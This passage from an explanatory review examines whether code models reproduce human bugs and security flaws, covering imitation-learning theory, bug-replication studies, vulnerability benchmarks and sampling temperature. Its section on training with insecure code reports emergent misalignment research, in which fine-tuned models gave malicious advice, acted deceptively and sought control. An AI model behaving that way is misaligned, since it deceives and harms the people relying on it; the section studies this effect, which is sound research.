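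*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. Its GIF reader once crashed on images with a width of zero, although the library's other image readers rejected them. GPT-5.4 had to rewrite part of the GIF reader using different selections of surrounding code. It reproduced the flaw in every run with the four selections that lacked a check for zero width, but when the selection included another reader's check, it copied that check every time.

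Across 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, Yu and colleagues found that adding one insecure example to the context raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points, even when the context also contained the right safeguard. Security-themed code from a different project had almost no effect, which again suggests that specific patterns in the context affect the output more than its general theme does.

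Not every study finds an effect. In *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, six models reproduced vulnerabilities only 1.0 to 5.5 percent more often after seeing vulnerable code, a difference that could be due to chance. Their baseline rate of vulnerable code was 45 percent. The study used short functions as examples, whereas the C and C++ tasks required agents to work from the surrounding project, which may partly explain the disagreement.

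### Errors over many steps

A coding agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and each step builds on the earlier ones. Its training data shows what a demonstrator did after the demonstrator's own steps, but the agent has to continue from its own, including its mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

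cost(model) ≤ cost(demonstrator) + T²ε

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the model departs from the demonstrator's choice in situations that the demonstrator reached. A single departure can lead to a situation that the training data does not cover, and in the worst case the model gets every remaining step wrong. The model has T opportunities to depart, each with up to T steps of damage, so the bound on the extra loss is T²ε. With 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, a model that someone always put back on course would depart 0.1 times on average, while the bound allows an extra loss of 10. The extra loss is smaller on most tasks, but on some it does grow with the square of T.

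The first term on the right covers the demonstrator's own errors, and the second covers only failures to imitate. Even if ε were zero, the model would still have the demonstrator's error rate.

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to reduce the second term. The model attempts the task, and the demonstrator then supplies the step they would have taken in each situation the model reached. The developer adds these corrections to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. Apart from a constant, the extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. When mistakes are easy to recover from, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps. DAgger does not reduce the first term, because a programmer who pastes input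 into queries will do the same in the corrections.

Researchers have adapted the idea to coding agents, with a stronger model as the demonstrator. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, let a smaller model start repairing a program and switched to a stronger one at a random point. They kept the sessions whose final code passed the unit tests, and trained the smaller model on the stronger model's part. In one session, the smaller model searched for 29 turns without finding the bug before the stronger one took over and fixed it. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 14 percent more real GitHub problems when trained this way than with ordinary imitation of complete sessions, and one with 32 billion solved 13 percent more. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies a similar method to two smaller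 models.

Later theory shows that the quadratic penalty can be avoided. The log losses of a program's tokens add up to the log loss of the whole program, so a model that learns to predict tokens also learns a distribution over complete programs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses this to prove that the number of demonstrations required for a given accuracy need not grow with the length of the task. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrator exactly, that the model uses the same parameters at every step, and that the total score has a fixed range, such as pass or fail for the whole program.

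If every step adds to the score separately, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the number of steps when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and can grow with the square of the number of steps when the demonstrator's choices vary. Choices vary in a corpus written by many programmers, because they continue the same code in different ways.

The assumption that a model can match its source exactly is also doubtful, since a model of limited size can hardly represent all public code perfectly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) that without this assumption, errors can again increase with length. In the worst case, the trained model is further from the source than the best available model by a factor that grows with the number of tokens. Every training objective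 that adds up a separate loss for each token has this weakness.

Rohatgi and colleagues also describe how close imitation affects the quality of a model's programs. If a program scores 1 for being correct and 0 otherwise, the model's average score differs from the demonstrators' by at most the distance between their two distributions over whole programs. As imitation improves, this distance shrinks, so the model's error rate must approach the demonstrators' rate, whether it started out higher or lower.

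A model's own mistakes can also act like the buggy examples in the Codex experiment. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) first consider a model that is 99 percent accurate at each step and never corrects itself. It would complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. In practice, accuracy per step fell as tasks went on. To find out why, the researchers had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this was true of very large models too.

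Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to produce the most probable continuation of what came before. If so, imitation training partly causes this kind of compounding, and developers can reduce it.

### Errors without a faulty source

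The bound by Kalai and colleagues, described earlier, applies even to an error-free corpus. The reasoning is closely related to the 30 percent example. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise replies that it does not know, makes no errors, but it matches the corpus very poorly and has a high loss. Training favours models that spread their probability as the corpus does, and where the corpus shows no pattern, some of that probability goes to wrong answers.

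The bound is nearly exact for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that makes hardly any more errors than the bound requires.

Errors can also arise because a model is too limited for the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. Such a model cannot determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the word that indicates which is correct is more than two words back. If both cases are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, even if its training data is clean. A code model has a similar problem when it is not given the file that shows whether the program has already checked the visitor's input.

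The bound does not count errors copied from the data, so a pure imitator trained on the example corpus would probably make other mistakes beyond its 30 percent.

### What the base-rate argument assumes

The example has 1,000 programmers continue exactly the same context, but in a real corpus a long stretch of code rarely occurs twice unless someone copied it. A model therefore has to combine evidence from similar contexts, and nobody chooses which ones. A researcher might find flaws in 20 percent of login pages, while the model's behaviour on login pages reflects the flaw rate for database code in general.

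A user's request may also differ from anything in the corpus, or may steer the model towards the corpus's better code. In the web application tests by Sun and colleagues, adding one sentence that asked for good security practice substantially improved the programs that all three agents wrote in an empty folder. The corpus frequencies were the same with and without that sentence, so a single base rate cannot predict both results.

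The argument applies to a model whose training ends with imitation. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities it gave to answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but afterwards the match was worse. For a current model, later training can therefore raise or lower the error rate learned from the corpus, and only measurements of the model's output can show the final rate. The change probably differs between flaws, and those that unit tests miss, such as the pasted-in query, may stay much closer to their rate in human code.

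## How often code models reproduce human bugs and vulnerabilities

A project's history keeps both a bug and its fix, so researchers can use it to test whether a model reproduces the bug. They cut a file off just before the faulty statement, have the model continue it, and check whether the result matches the bug or the fix.

### Completing code at the site of an old bug

*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, by Kevin Jesse and three colleagues, applied this test to "simple, stupid bugs" (SStuBs), which sit in a single statement and can be fixed with a small change. Examples include calling the wrong method or leaving out part of a condition. The team started with 63,923 SStuBs from 1,000 popular Java projects. They dropped every case in which the programmer had changed something else along with the bug, because the other change could have revealed the fix, and then removed duplicates.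 That left 16,899 pairs of a bug and its fix.

For each pair of buggy and fixed versions, the model received only the code before the bug, which was the same in both, and wrote 64 tokens. A completion counted as the bug or the fix only if it contained the whole statement exactly, apart from spaces and line breaks. The larger of two Codex models wrote the known bug 4,452 times, nearly twice as often as the known fix (2,267 times). The other 10,180 completions matched neither. The researchers read a sample of 401 of these and judged about 90 percent to be wrong in some other way.

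In the CodeGen family, the ratio fell from 1.94 to 1.30 as the models grew from 350 million to 16 billion parameters. Size doesn't fully explain the drop, since both Codex models had ratios close to two, and outside estimates put the larger one at about ten times the size of the largest CodeGen model.

Codex's two-to-one ratio of known bugs to known fixes comes only from places where a programmer went wrong, and such places are rare. SStuBs occur about once in every 1,600 lines. Suppose programmers write 1,000 statements of some kind and get 50 of them wrong. The test includes only those 50. On them, a model with Codex's rates would write the known bug about 13 times and the known fix about 7 times. The programmers wrote the bug all 50 times, so the model looks better than they do. But nobody has tested it on the 950 correct statements. If it got 5 percent of those wrong, it would add about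 48 errors of its own. The ratio therefore doesn't show how often Codex writes bugs in general, or whether Codex or the programmers made more mistakes overall.

Codex wrote the same faulty statement as the programmer in 26 percent of cases, more often than would be expected if its mistakes were unrelated to those of programmers. Either Codex had learned these particular bugs from its training data, or the preceding code tends to lead programmers and models into the same mistake.

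*LLMs are Bug Replicators*, by Liwei Guo and eight colleagues, includes a control that helps with the selection problem. The researchers took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects, and had seven models write the next line. They used a similarity score to classify each line as closer to the bug, closer to the fix or unlike both. On average, a model wrote 151 lines closer to the fix and 149 closer to the bug, while the remaining 246 or so resembled neither. As the control, the researchers picked 546 correct lines with the same structure, from the same files where possible. GPT-4 reproduced 30 percent of these ordinary lines exactly, but only 12 percent of the fixed versions of the buggy lines. All seven models did better on the ordinary lines. The nearly even split between correct and buggy lines therefore describes code that is unusually difficult for models.

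One of the study's examples suggests why these places are difficult. A program needed two iterators (objects for stepping through data), one for `p1` and one for `p2`. The programmer created the second from `p1` too, probably by copying the line above and forgetting to change the name. GPT-3.5 wrote the same wrong line. It may have memorised the file, but a model that simply continued the pattern of the preceding line would make the same mistake without having seen the bug.

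Exact copies might help to separate these explanations. The study reports that 44 percent of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the counts in its results table give about 40 percent (415 out of 1,043). The rate varied widely by model, from 15 percent for Gemma-7B to 83 percent for GPT-4o.

Guo's team interprets identical bugs as memorised. To check this, they retested two of the models on bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. GPT-4o's share of identical bugs fell from 83 to 21 percent, while Gemma-7B's rose slightly, from 15 to 19 percent. About a fifth of buggy lines therefore seem to match the historical bug even with little or no memorisation, perhaps because there are few ways to get a short line almost right. GPT-4o's much higher share on the older bugs then looks like memorisation. This estimate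 is rough, since the two collections may differ in more than age.

GPT-4o still wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones on the newer bugs, 567 compared with 542. Memorisation seems to have affected whether it repeated a bug word for word much more than how often it made mistakes. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also wrote nearly as many buggy lines as correct ones on the older bugs, 178 compared with 192.

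Tests that check whether a model's completion matches the buggy or fixed version of human code miss mistakes that no programmer has made. These mistakes fall into the large group of completions that match neither version. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) examined 333 faulty Python functions from three early models, including Codex, and sorted the bugs into ten patterns. In one case, the instructions asked for a list of a program's command-line options. Codex collected the options correctly but then sorted them without being asked, which made the result wrong. The researchers think a human programmer would rarely do this. Other functions referred to objects that did not exist.

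### Whether the models had seen the bugs

Programmers had fixed every bug in the Codex test by February 2019, and OpenAI gathered the training data in 2020 or later. The current version of each file should therefore have contained the fix, yet Codex wrote the bug more often than the fix. Copies in other projects may have kept the old code, as happens with orphan vulnerabilities, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

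In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models whose training data they could search. They tested five models on the same 16,899 pairs. Mellum-4B, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and the 3-, 7- and 15-billion-parameter versions of StarCoder2 had all learned much or all of their code from The Stack v2.

Searching 68 terabytes of code for every bug and every fix would be very slow, so the researchers used a compact index called a Data Portrait. Its makers divided each file into 50-character sequences, ignoring spaces and line breaks, and stored a short fingerprint of each. Any passage of at least 99 characters from an indexed file contains a complete sequence, so the researchers extended shorter statements to 99 characters with surrounding code from both sides before looking them up. The index gives a false match about once in 1,000 queries.

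The table shows how the pairs divided. Its last two columns give the share of pairs in which StarCoder2-7B favoured the fix, by two measures explained below.

| Found in The Stack v2 | Pairs | Share of pairs | Average commits before the fix | Fix favoured, geometric mean | Fix favoured, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 | 57% | 76% |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 | 51% | 73% |
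| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 | 62% | 68% |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 | 44% | 78% |

The corpus contained more of the fixes than the bugs, so a model that repeated whichever version it had seen would write more fixes than bugs, and would write neither in two thirds of the cases.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues had each model complete every context five times and checked the results for exact matches with the buggy and fixed versions. In all four groups, the models more often produced the bug and never the fix than the reverse. Bugs were most frequent when the corpus contained only the bug and least frequent when it contained neither version. When it contained only the fix, the number of fixes rose modestly for the StarCoder2 models and hardly at all for SmolLM3.

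Copying can explain only part of this. It would explain why models produced the bug more often after seeing it in training. But the models also favoured the bug when they could not have copied it, because their training data contained only the fix or neither version.

Imitation in a broader sense could still be the cause, because a model also learns from similar contexts. At many places in the test, the wrong choice is probably the usual one. The second iterator is an example, because repeating the object's name from the line above is correct in most code. The examples that lead a model into such a mistake may contain no error, so removing known bugs from the corpus would leave those examples in place.

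The code before a bug may also not show what the programmer intended. Jesse's team tested this by inserting an automatically generated comment just before the missing statement. The larger Codex model then wrote the fix 5,149 times, up from 2,267. It also wrote the bug somewhat more often, 5,329 times, but the ratio of bugs to fixes fell to 1.03. The comparison is a little unfair, because the comments were generated from the fixed statement and could hint at the answer. When they were generated from the buggy statement instead, the ratio for Codex still fell, to about 1.6, but it rose for all the PolyCoder and CodeGen models. So Codex could often write the correct statement, and how often it did depended heavily on the information in the context about the code's purpose.

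The exposure groups also differ in how long their bugs survived, which makes them hard to compare. Bugs in the bug-only group survived for about 14,000 commits on average, three times as long as those in the group where the corpus had neither version. A bug that survives that long is probably hard to notice, and a model might write it more often for that reason, whether or not the bug was in its training data. The Codex results have the same pattern. The bugs that the larger model reproduced had taken programmers a median of 265 commits to fix, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the fix. Long survival also gives a bug more time to spread and enter a corpus, so it is difficult to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of being hard to notice without controlling the training data.

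### Do the models "know" the fix is better?

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that the models gave to the tokens of each version, without having the models write anything. They tried several ways of combining these probabilities into one score. One was the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the probabilities, where n is the number of tokens. Another was the minimum, which is the probability of the least likely token.

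StarCoder2-7B gave the fix a higher geometric mean token probability than the bug in 62 percent of pairs when only the fix had been in the corpus, and in 44 percent when only the bug had been. The shares were 64 and 47 percent for Mellum-4B, and 54 and 44 percent for SmolLM3. The paper describes Mellum-4B as an exception on a related measure, perplexity. But perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean, so the two measures must always favour the same version, and the exception is probably an error in the table.

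The minimum favoured the fix in 68 to 79 percent of pairs across all models and exposure groups. In all three models with published scores, it favoured the fix more often when the corpus had contained only the bug than when it had contained only the fix, which is the opposite of what exposure should cause. The researchers conclude that a model "knows" the fix should be more probable, but that token selection can still produce the bug.

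That conclusion is too strong, because the version with the higher minimum token probability is not always the one the model is more likely to write. Suppose the fix has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, and the bug has three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The fix has the higher minimum, 0.3 compared with 0.2. But the probability of writing the whole fix is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent, while the probability of writing the whole bug is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 16.2 percent. A model that samples exactly according to these probabilities will therefore write the bug six times as often as the fix. The minimum may still be useful for choosing between finished suggestions.

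The effect of exposure also depended on the type of bug. When the mistake was a wrong operator, such as a plus instead of a minus, the scores favoured the fix whichever version had been in the corpus. When it was a wrong number, the scores tended to favour the version in the corpus, as they would for a memorised fact. By the geometric mean, Mellum-4B favoured the correct number in 87 pairs and the wrong one in 31 after exposure to the fix, compared with 56 and 102 after exposure to the bug. This is probably because the surrounding code often shows which operator is needed but may give no clue to the right number.

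These results have several limits. Exact matching rejects a correct statement that differs from the fix by a single name. It may also undercount fixes relative to bugs, because the fixes tend to be longer and longer statements are harder to reproduce exactly. In the exposure check, a matching sequence of 50 characters might consist largely of surrounding code and leave out the characters that differ between the buggy and fixed versions. Two of the StarCoder2 models were trained on a smaller edition of The Stack v2, so their training data may not include everything in the index.

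The largest of these models has 15 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of today's leading models. The researchers found little difference between the three sizes of StarCoder2, but that range is too narrow to predict results for models many times larger, which have also had extensive reinforcement learning. The choice of models was also limited because only two of the 50 best models on a popular coding benchmark had open training data, and both were versions of StarCoder2.

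### Security flaws

Research on security began with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that originally ran on Codex. Pearce and colleagues wrote 54 unfinished programs in C and Python, each of which invited one of 18 types of weakness, and had Copilot complete them. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reuses the results, in which 477 of 1,084 valid programs (44 percent) were vulnerable. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes two later studies with lower rates. A 2023 replication found flaws in about 27 percent of Copilot's programs, and an analysis of snippets from Copilot and two similar tools found flaws in nearly 30 percent of the Python code and 25 percent of the JavaScript.

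Like the SStuB ratio, the 44 percent comes from deliberately risky situations, and it has no human figure for comparison. Asare and colleagues compared Copilot with the programmers who had originally introduced a set of vulnerabilities and, according to Tambon and colleagues, found that Copilot does not produce the same vulnerabilities as people do. Human and generated flaws therefore overlap only partly, although the overlap can be very large for a particular snippet, as it was when chatbots wrote the Node.js file server.

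The measured rate of vulnerabilities can depend as much on the method of checking as on the model. de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, cite a test of Copilot in which a static analysis tool found the expected weakness in 18 percent of the samples, while people who read the same samples found it in 74 percent. Many newer studies therefore run the generated program and attack it.

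In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether current coding agents reproduce 150 real vulnerabilities, most of them public CVEs. For each one, they deleted the code that had contained the flaw and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. The description never mentioned security. Each task had three versions, in which the agent had to replace a function, a whole file or a large part of the project. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether it resisted an attack that had succeeded against the original.

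This test is similar to the SStuB test, but it compares what the code does instead of its exact wording. An agent fails if its code has the same vulnerability as the human programmer's code, even if the two programs look different. The researchers confirmed beforehand that the original code failed the security tests and the repaired code passed them.

The six agents produced working code in 74 to 91 percent of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1 percent, and the others ranged from 16 to 25 percent. So every agent wrote working but vulnerable code in at least 48 percent of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 avoided the flaw in all three versions of the task for only 12 percent of the vulnerabilities.

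Each task comes from a place where a programmer left a vulnerability, and the researchers favoured the hardest cases, selecting public CVEs in large projects where the fix had changed many files and lines. These numbers therefore do not mean that three quarters of the code from current agents is insecure.

Models score much higher on other tests. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote web applications that were correct and secure in 61 percent of cases. The share rose to 82 percent when the prompt included a reminder tailored to the task's security risks, though the sample was only 28 tasks. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), the agent Claude Code, running Sonnet-5.5, produced working and secure code in 86.7 percent of attempts at 48 tasks. Claude Fable 5 is newer and stronger than Claude Opus 4.5 but scored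 far lower on a different test, so the choice of tasks must account for much of the difference. De Moura and colleagues report that newer models write safer code than older ones on the same tasks.

Some weaknesses are easier to prevent than others. SQL injection, the flaw in the pasted-in query, is now among the easiest. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt and one kind of extra training on five models, and all four methods could eliminate it. Missing checks on user input and missing limits on the number of requests were much more persistent. De Moura and colleagues found that most of the 32 models they tested still wrote code that allowed log injection, in which an attacker adds line breaks to their input to create false entries in a program's log. A plausible reason is that programming courses warn constantly about SQL injection but rarely about log injection.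 Human code and writing would then contain many more examples of how to prevent SQL injection, but none of these studies measured the training data.

Mou and colleagues report that most of the 20 models they tested were good at identifying vulnerable programs but also wrote many themselves. The evidence for the first finding is weaker than it looks, because 477 of the 531 test programs were vulnerable. A model that called every program vulnerable would score 94.64 percent on the study's combined measure of accuracy. Two of the models, Qwen1.5-14B-chat and ChatGLM3-6B, have exactly this score.

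*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) used a more natural test, giving three models 300 Stack Overflow questions that contained vulnerable code but asked about something else. In one, a programmer asked why extra characters appeared at the end of each web address in a file. The code also switched off the check that a website is genuine. Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 all solved the character problem, but none mentioned the disabled check. Overall, the models warned about the vulnerable code in only 12.6 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. These models are now old, but the newer agents that Sun and colleagues tested also wrote code with flaws that the agents could usually identify on review.

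### Training a model on insecure code

All the studies discussed so far examined models that others had trained. A more direct method is to choose the training data, and the best-known experiment that did this with insecure code had an unexpected result.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code given to users who had not asked for anything insecure. Afterwards, the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for instance by giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. Models trained on secure code did not show this effect, nor did models trained on insecure code with a stated educational purpose. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

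The code in the educational examples was insecure too, so the flaws alone cannot explain the change in behaviour. The conversations differed in what they implied about why someone would write such code. Giving vulnerable code to a student who wants to study it is helpful, but giving it without warning to a user who will rely on it is careless or hostile. On this reading, the model learned what sort of author would write these answers and then behaved like that author elsewhere. Models can similarly adjust their predictions to the apparent skill of a chess player or programmer.

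Other researchers have since reproduced the main result. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, each with one version fine-tuned on insecure code and another fine-tuned on secure code with the same settings. The insecure-code version of every model scored worse on alignment than the original on eight open-ended questions, each answered 30 times. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the type of bad behaviour depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations.

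Researchers disagree about how much these changes reveal about a model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on insecure code also made some answers incoherent, which led later researchers to use other kinds of data, such as risky financial advice. It suggests that part of the effect may be forgetting, in which new training erases some of the good behaviour from earlier training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in answer length.

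The effect may also be avoidable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) followed models through 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned on average 93 percent of the insecure coding task, and never less than 75 percent, before any misalignment appeared. A model picks up the flaws in the code quickly, and the wider change in behaviour comes later, if at all. A developer could therefore stop training early and have a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves normally.

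The wider change has no settled explanation. Soligo and colleagues found similar patterns of internal activity in separately fine-tuned models, and could use a pattern from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether the same components produce the behaviour in each model. *Follow the Gradient* describes one proposal, that the effect is broad because general misalignment is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than learning to misbehave only in code.

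None of this shows that ordinary bugs in public code make models malicious. The models had already finished their normal training and were then fine-tuned only on insecure answers. In a pretraining corpus, vulnerable files are mixed with a much larger number of sound ones, and their authors usually made honest mistakes.

### Ranking the evidence

Matching a model's output to old bugs is the weakest evidence that models inherit errors. It shows that models and programmers often make the same mistake in the same place, but the iterator example shows how this can happen without the error passing from human code to the model. The security tests based on real vulnerabilities use current models and far better checks, but they have the same weakness because the researchers did not know what the agents had seen in training.

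Measuring whether the training corpus contained a bug gives better evidence. Al-Kaswan and colleagues could rule out direct copying from The Stack v2 for most of their pairs, and they found more bugs where the corpus contained the bug. But they did not choose which bugs the models saw, and the bugs that reached the corpus without their fixes had survived much longer than the rest. Models very likely memorise particular bugs, as GPT-4o's results on old and new faults also suggest, but the share of all model errors that this causes is unknown.

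Controlled training experiments provide the strongest evidence, leaving little doubt that a model fine-tuned on insecure code learns to write insecure code. However, the emergent misalignment experiments used a high concentration of flawed examples, so they cannot show how much a model's error rate would change if a flaw were present in, say, 2 percent of the relevant code instead of 20. Experiments that train otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered code come closer to measuring that effect.

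## Whether a model can be more reliable than its demonstrations

Imitation training rewards a model for matching what people wrote, so the perfect imitator in the earlier example wrote a flaw 30 percent of the time, as programmers did. A simple argument is that a model trained this way can be no more reliable than the programmers it imitates, since more data or a larger model would only bring its error rate closer to theirs.

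Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *Transcendence*. They consider several experts who answer the same questions equally often, and a model that learns the exact mixture of their answers. If the model samples its answers from that mixture, its average score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's score, even with unlimited data. The model could still be more reliable than many of the experts, so Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" only for a model that outperforms every expert in its data.

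The proof assumes that each expert contributes equally to every topic. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Suppose one programmer specialises in databases and another in graphics. Each writes sound code 90 percent of the time in their own field and 50 percent of the time in the other's, or 70 percent overall if the two fields come up equally often. If each field's specialist wrote 90 percent of the training code in that field, and the other programmer wrote the rest, a model that matches this mixture will write sound code 86 percent of the time. The model is more reliable overall than either programmer because most of its training code in each field came from the specialist.

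Public code does not always work like this. Programmers who understand web security probably use an established library to serve files, so the hand-written file servers in a corpus, such as the Node.js one, would come mainly from people who know less about security.

The ceiling argument also assumes that the model samples directly from the probabilities it learned and that its training ends with imitation, but developers can change how it samples or train it further.

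### Sampling temperature

Sampling temperature, T, is a setting that makes a model favour its likeliest outputs more or less strongly. At T = 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. At any other temperature, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T)

Suppose a model can write only two versions of a program, one flawed and one sound. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares the probability of each version and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model learned the flawed version at 30 percent, its probability falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5 percent. If the model learned it at 60 percent, its probability rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent.

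| Temperature | Flaw learned at 30% | Flaw learned at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 69.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 88.4% |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% |

A low temperature thus removes a mistake that a minority of programmers make and entrenches one that the majority make.

When the demonstrations include more than two versions of the code, lowering the temperature can make a flaw more common even if most demonstrations are sound. If 30 percent of them copy one flawed snippet and the other 70 percent are split equally among seven sound solutions, the flawed snippet is the most likely single output. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 then raises the flaw rate from 30 to 56 percent, and near zero the model almost always writes the flawed snippet.

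Lowering the sampling temperature can also make a model more reliable than the programmers it learned from. If 60 percent of programmers get something wrong in six equally common ways and the other 40 percent all write the same correct version, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the flaw rate from 60 to 27 percent, and a temperature near zero brings it close to zero.

These examples treat a program as a single choice. But a model applies the temperature to one token at a time, so the figures for a whole program can differ.

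### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform all the experts it was trained on at sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would outperform them by always choosing its most likely answer. Choosing that answer works like a vote among the experts. In the simplest case they analyse, a single expert usually answers correctly but sometimes picks an answer at random. The right answer is then more common than any wrong one, so a model trained on this expert's answers can outperform the expert.

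To test the idea, they trained small models on chess games from the website Lichess. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and another on games by players rated up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of each game record, without being given the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength.

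The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, reaching ratings of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably well until they make one blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the good move can still be the most common choice in each position. An analysis of games played by the model capped at 1000 fits this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

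The same reasoning may explain why the third model didn't improve, since a vote among players who all lack the same knowledge can't supply it. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' choices were less varied in the data with the higher caps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes.

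This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Most of the positions that could be compared came from openings and endgames, and there were only three models. The two that improved stopped at around 1500, so the limit may partly reflect their small size. Zhang and colleagues say the experiment shows errors being removed but gives no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

### Scattered and shared mistakes in code

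Whether a low temperature helps depends on how mistakes are distributed across tasks. Two corpora could each have a flaw rate of 30 percent. In one, programmers get every task wrong 30 percent of the time. In the other, all programmers get the same 30 percent of tasks wrong and the rest right. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator of either corpus also has a flaw rate of 30 percent. At a temperature near zero, the rate falls to 0 for the first corpus and stays at 30 percent for the second.

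Abreu and colleagues showed that a model can be more reliable than its demonstrations when the errors in them are independent. They simulated experts who each knew some of a set of invented facts about fictional people and places and had random false beliefs about the rest, then trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right only 20 percent of the time, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0. About 20 experts would give the right answer to a question, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was the most common. At temperature 1, the model was about as accurate as an individual expert. Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely this independent.

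Many coding errors vary from one programmer to the next. One types the wrong variable name and another counts one item too many, while the correct version remains the most common. Copying concentrates errors instead, because one person's mistake is then counted many times. People can also make the same mistake independently, as several developers apparently did when they judged the Node.js file server to be safe.

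Log injection looks like a shared mistake of this kind. It persisted in most of the models that de Moura and colleagues tested, and nearly all the working code for the relevant tasks had it, whichever company's model wrote the code. The same was true of HTTP response splitting, in which an attacker uses line breaks to take control of part of a website's response, except that OpenAI's models did somewhat better. The fix for both is to remove line breaks from the input. Seven companies trained these models separately, so the shared omission suggests that the code the models learned from often lacks this step too, although the study did not examine any training data.

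De Moura and colleagues also tested models with 50 attempts at each task. All families did better than with one attempt, but on some tasks a model produced working programs, none of them secure. Random slips would rarely give that result. If a model wrote the flaw independently 30 percent of the time, the chance of 50 flawed programs in a row would be negligible.

### Predicting a mistake and making it

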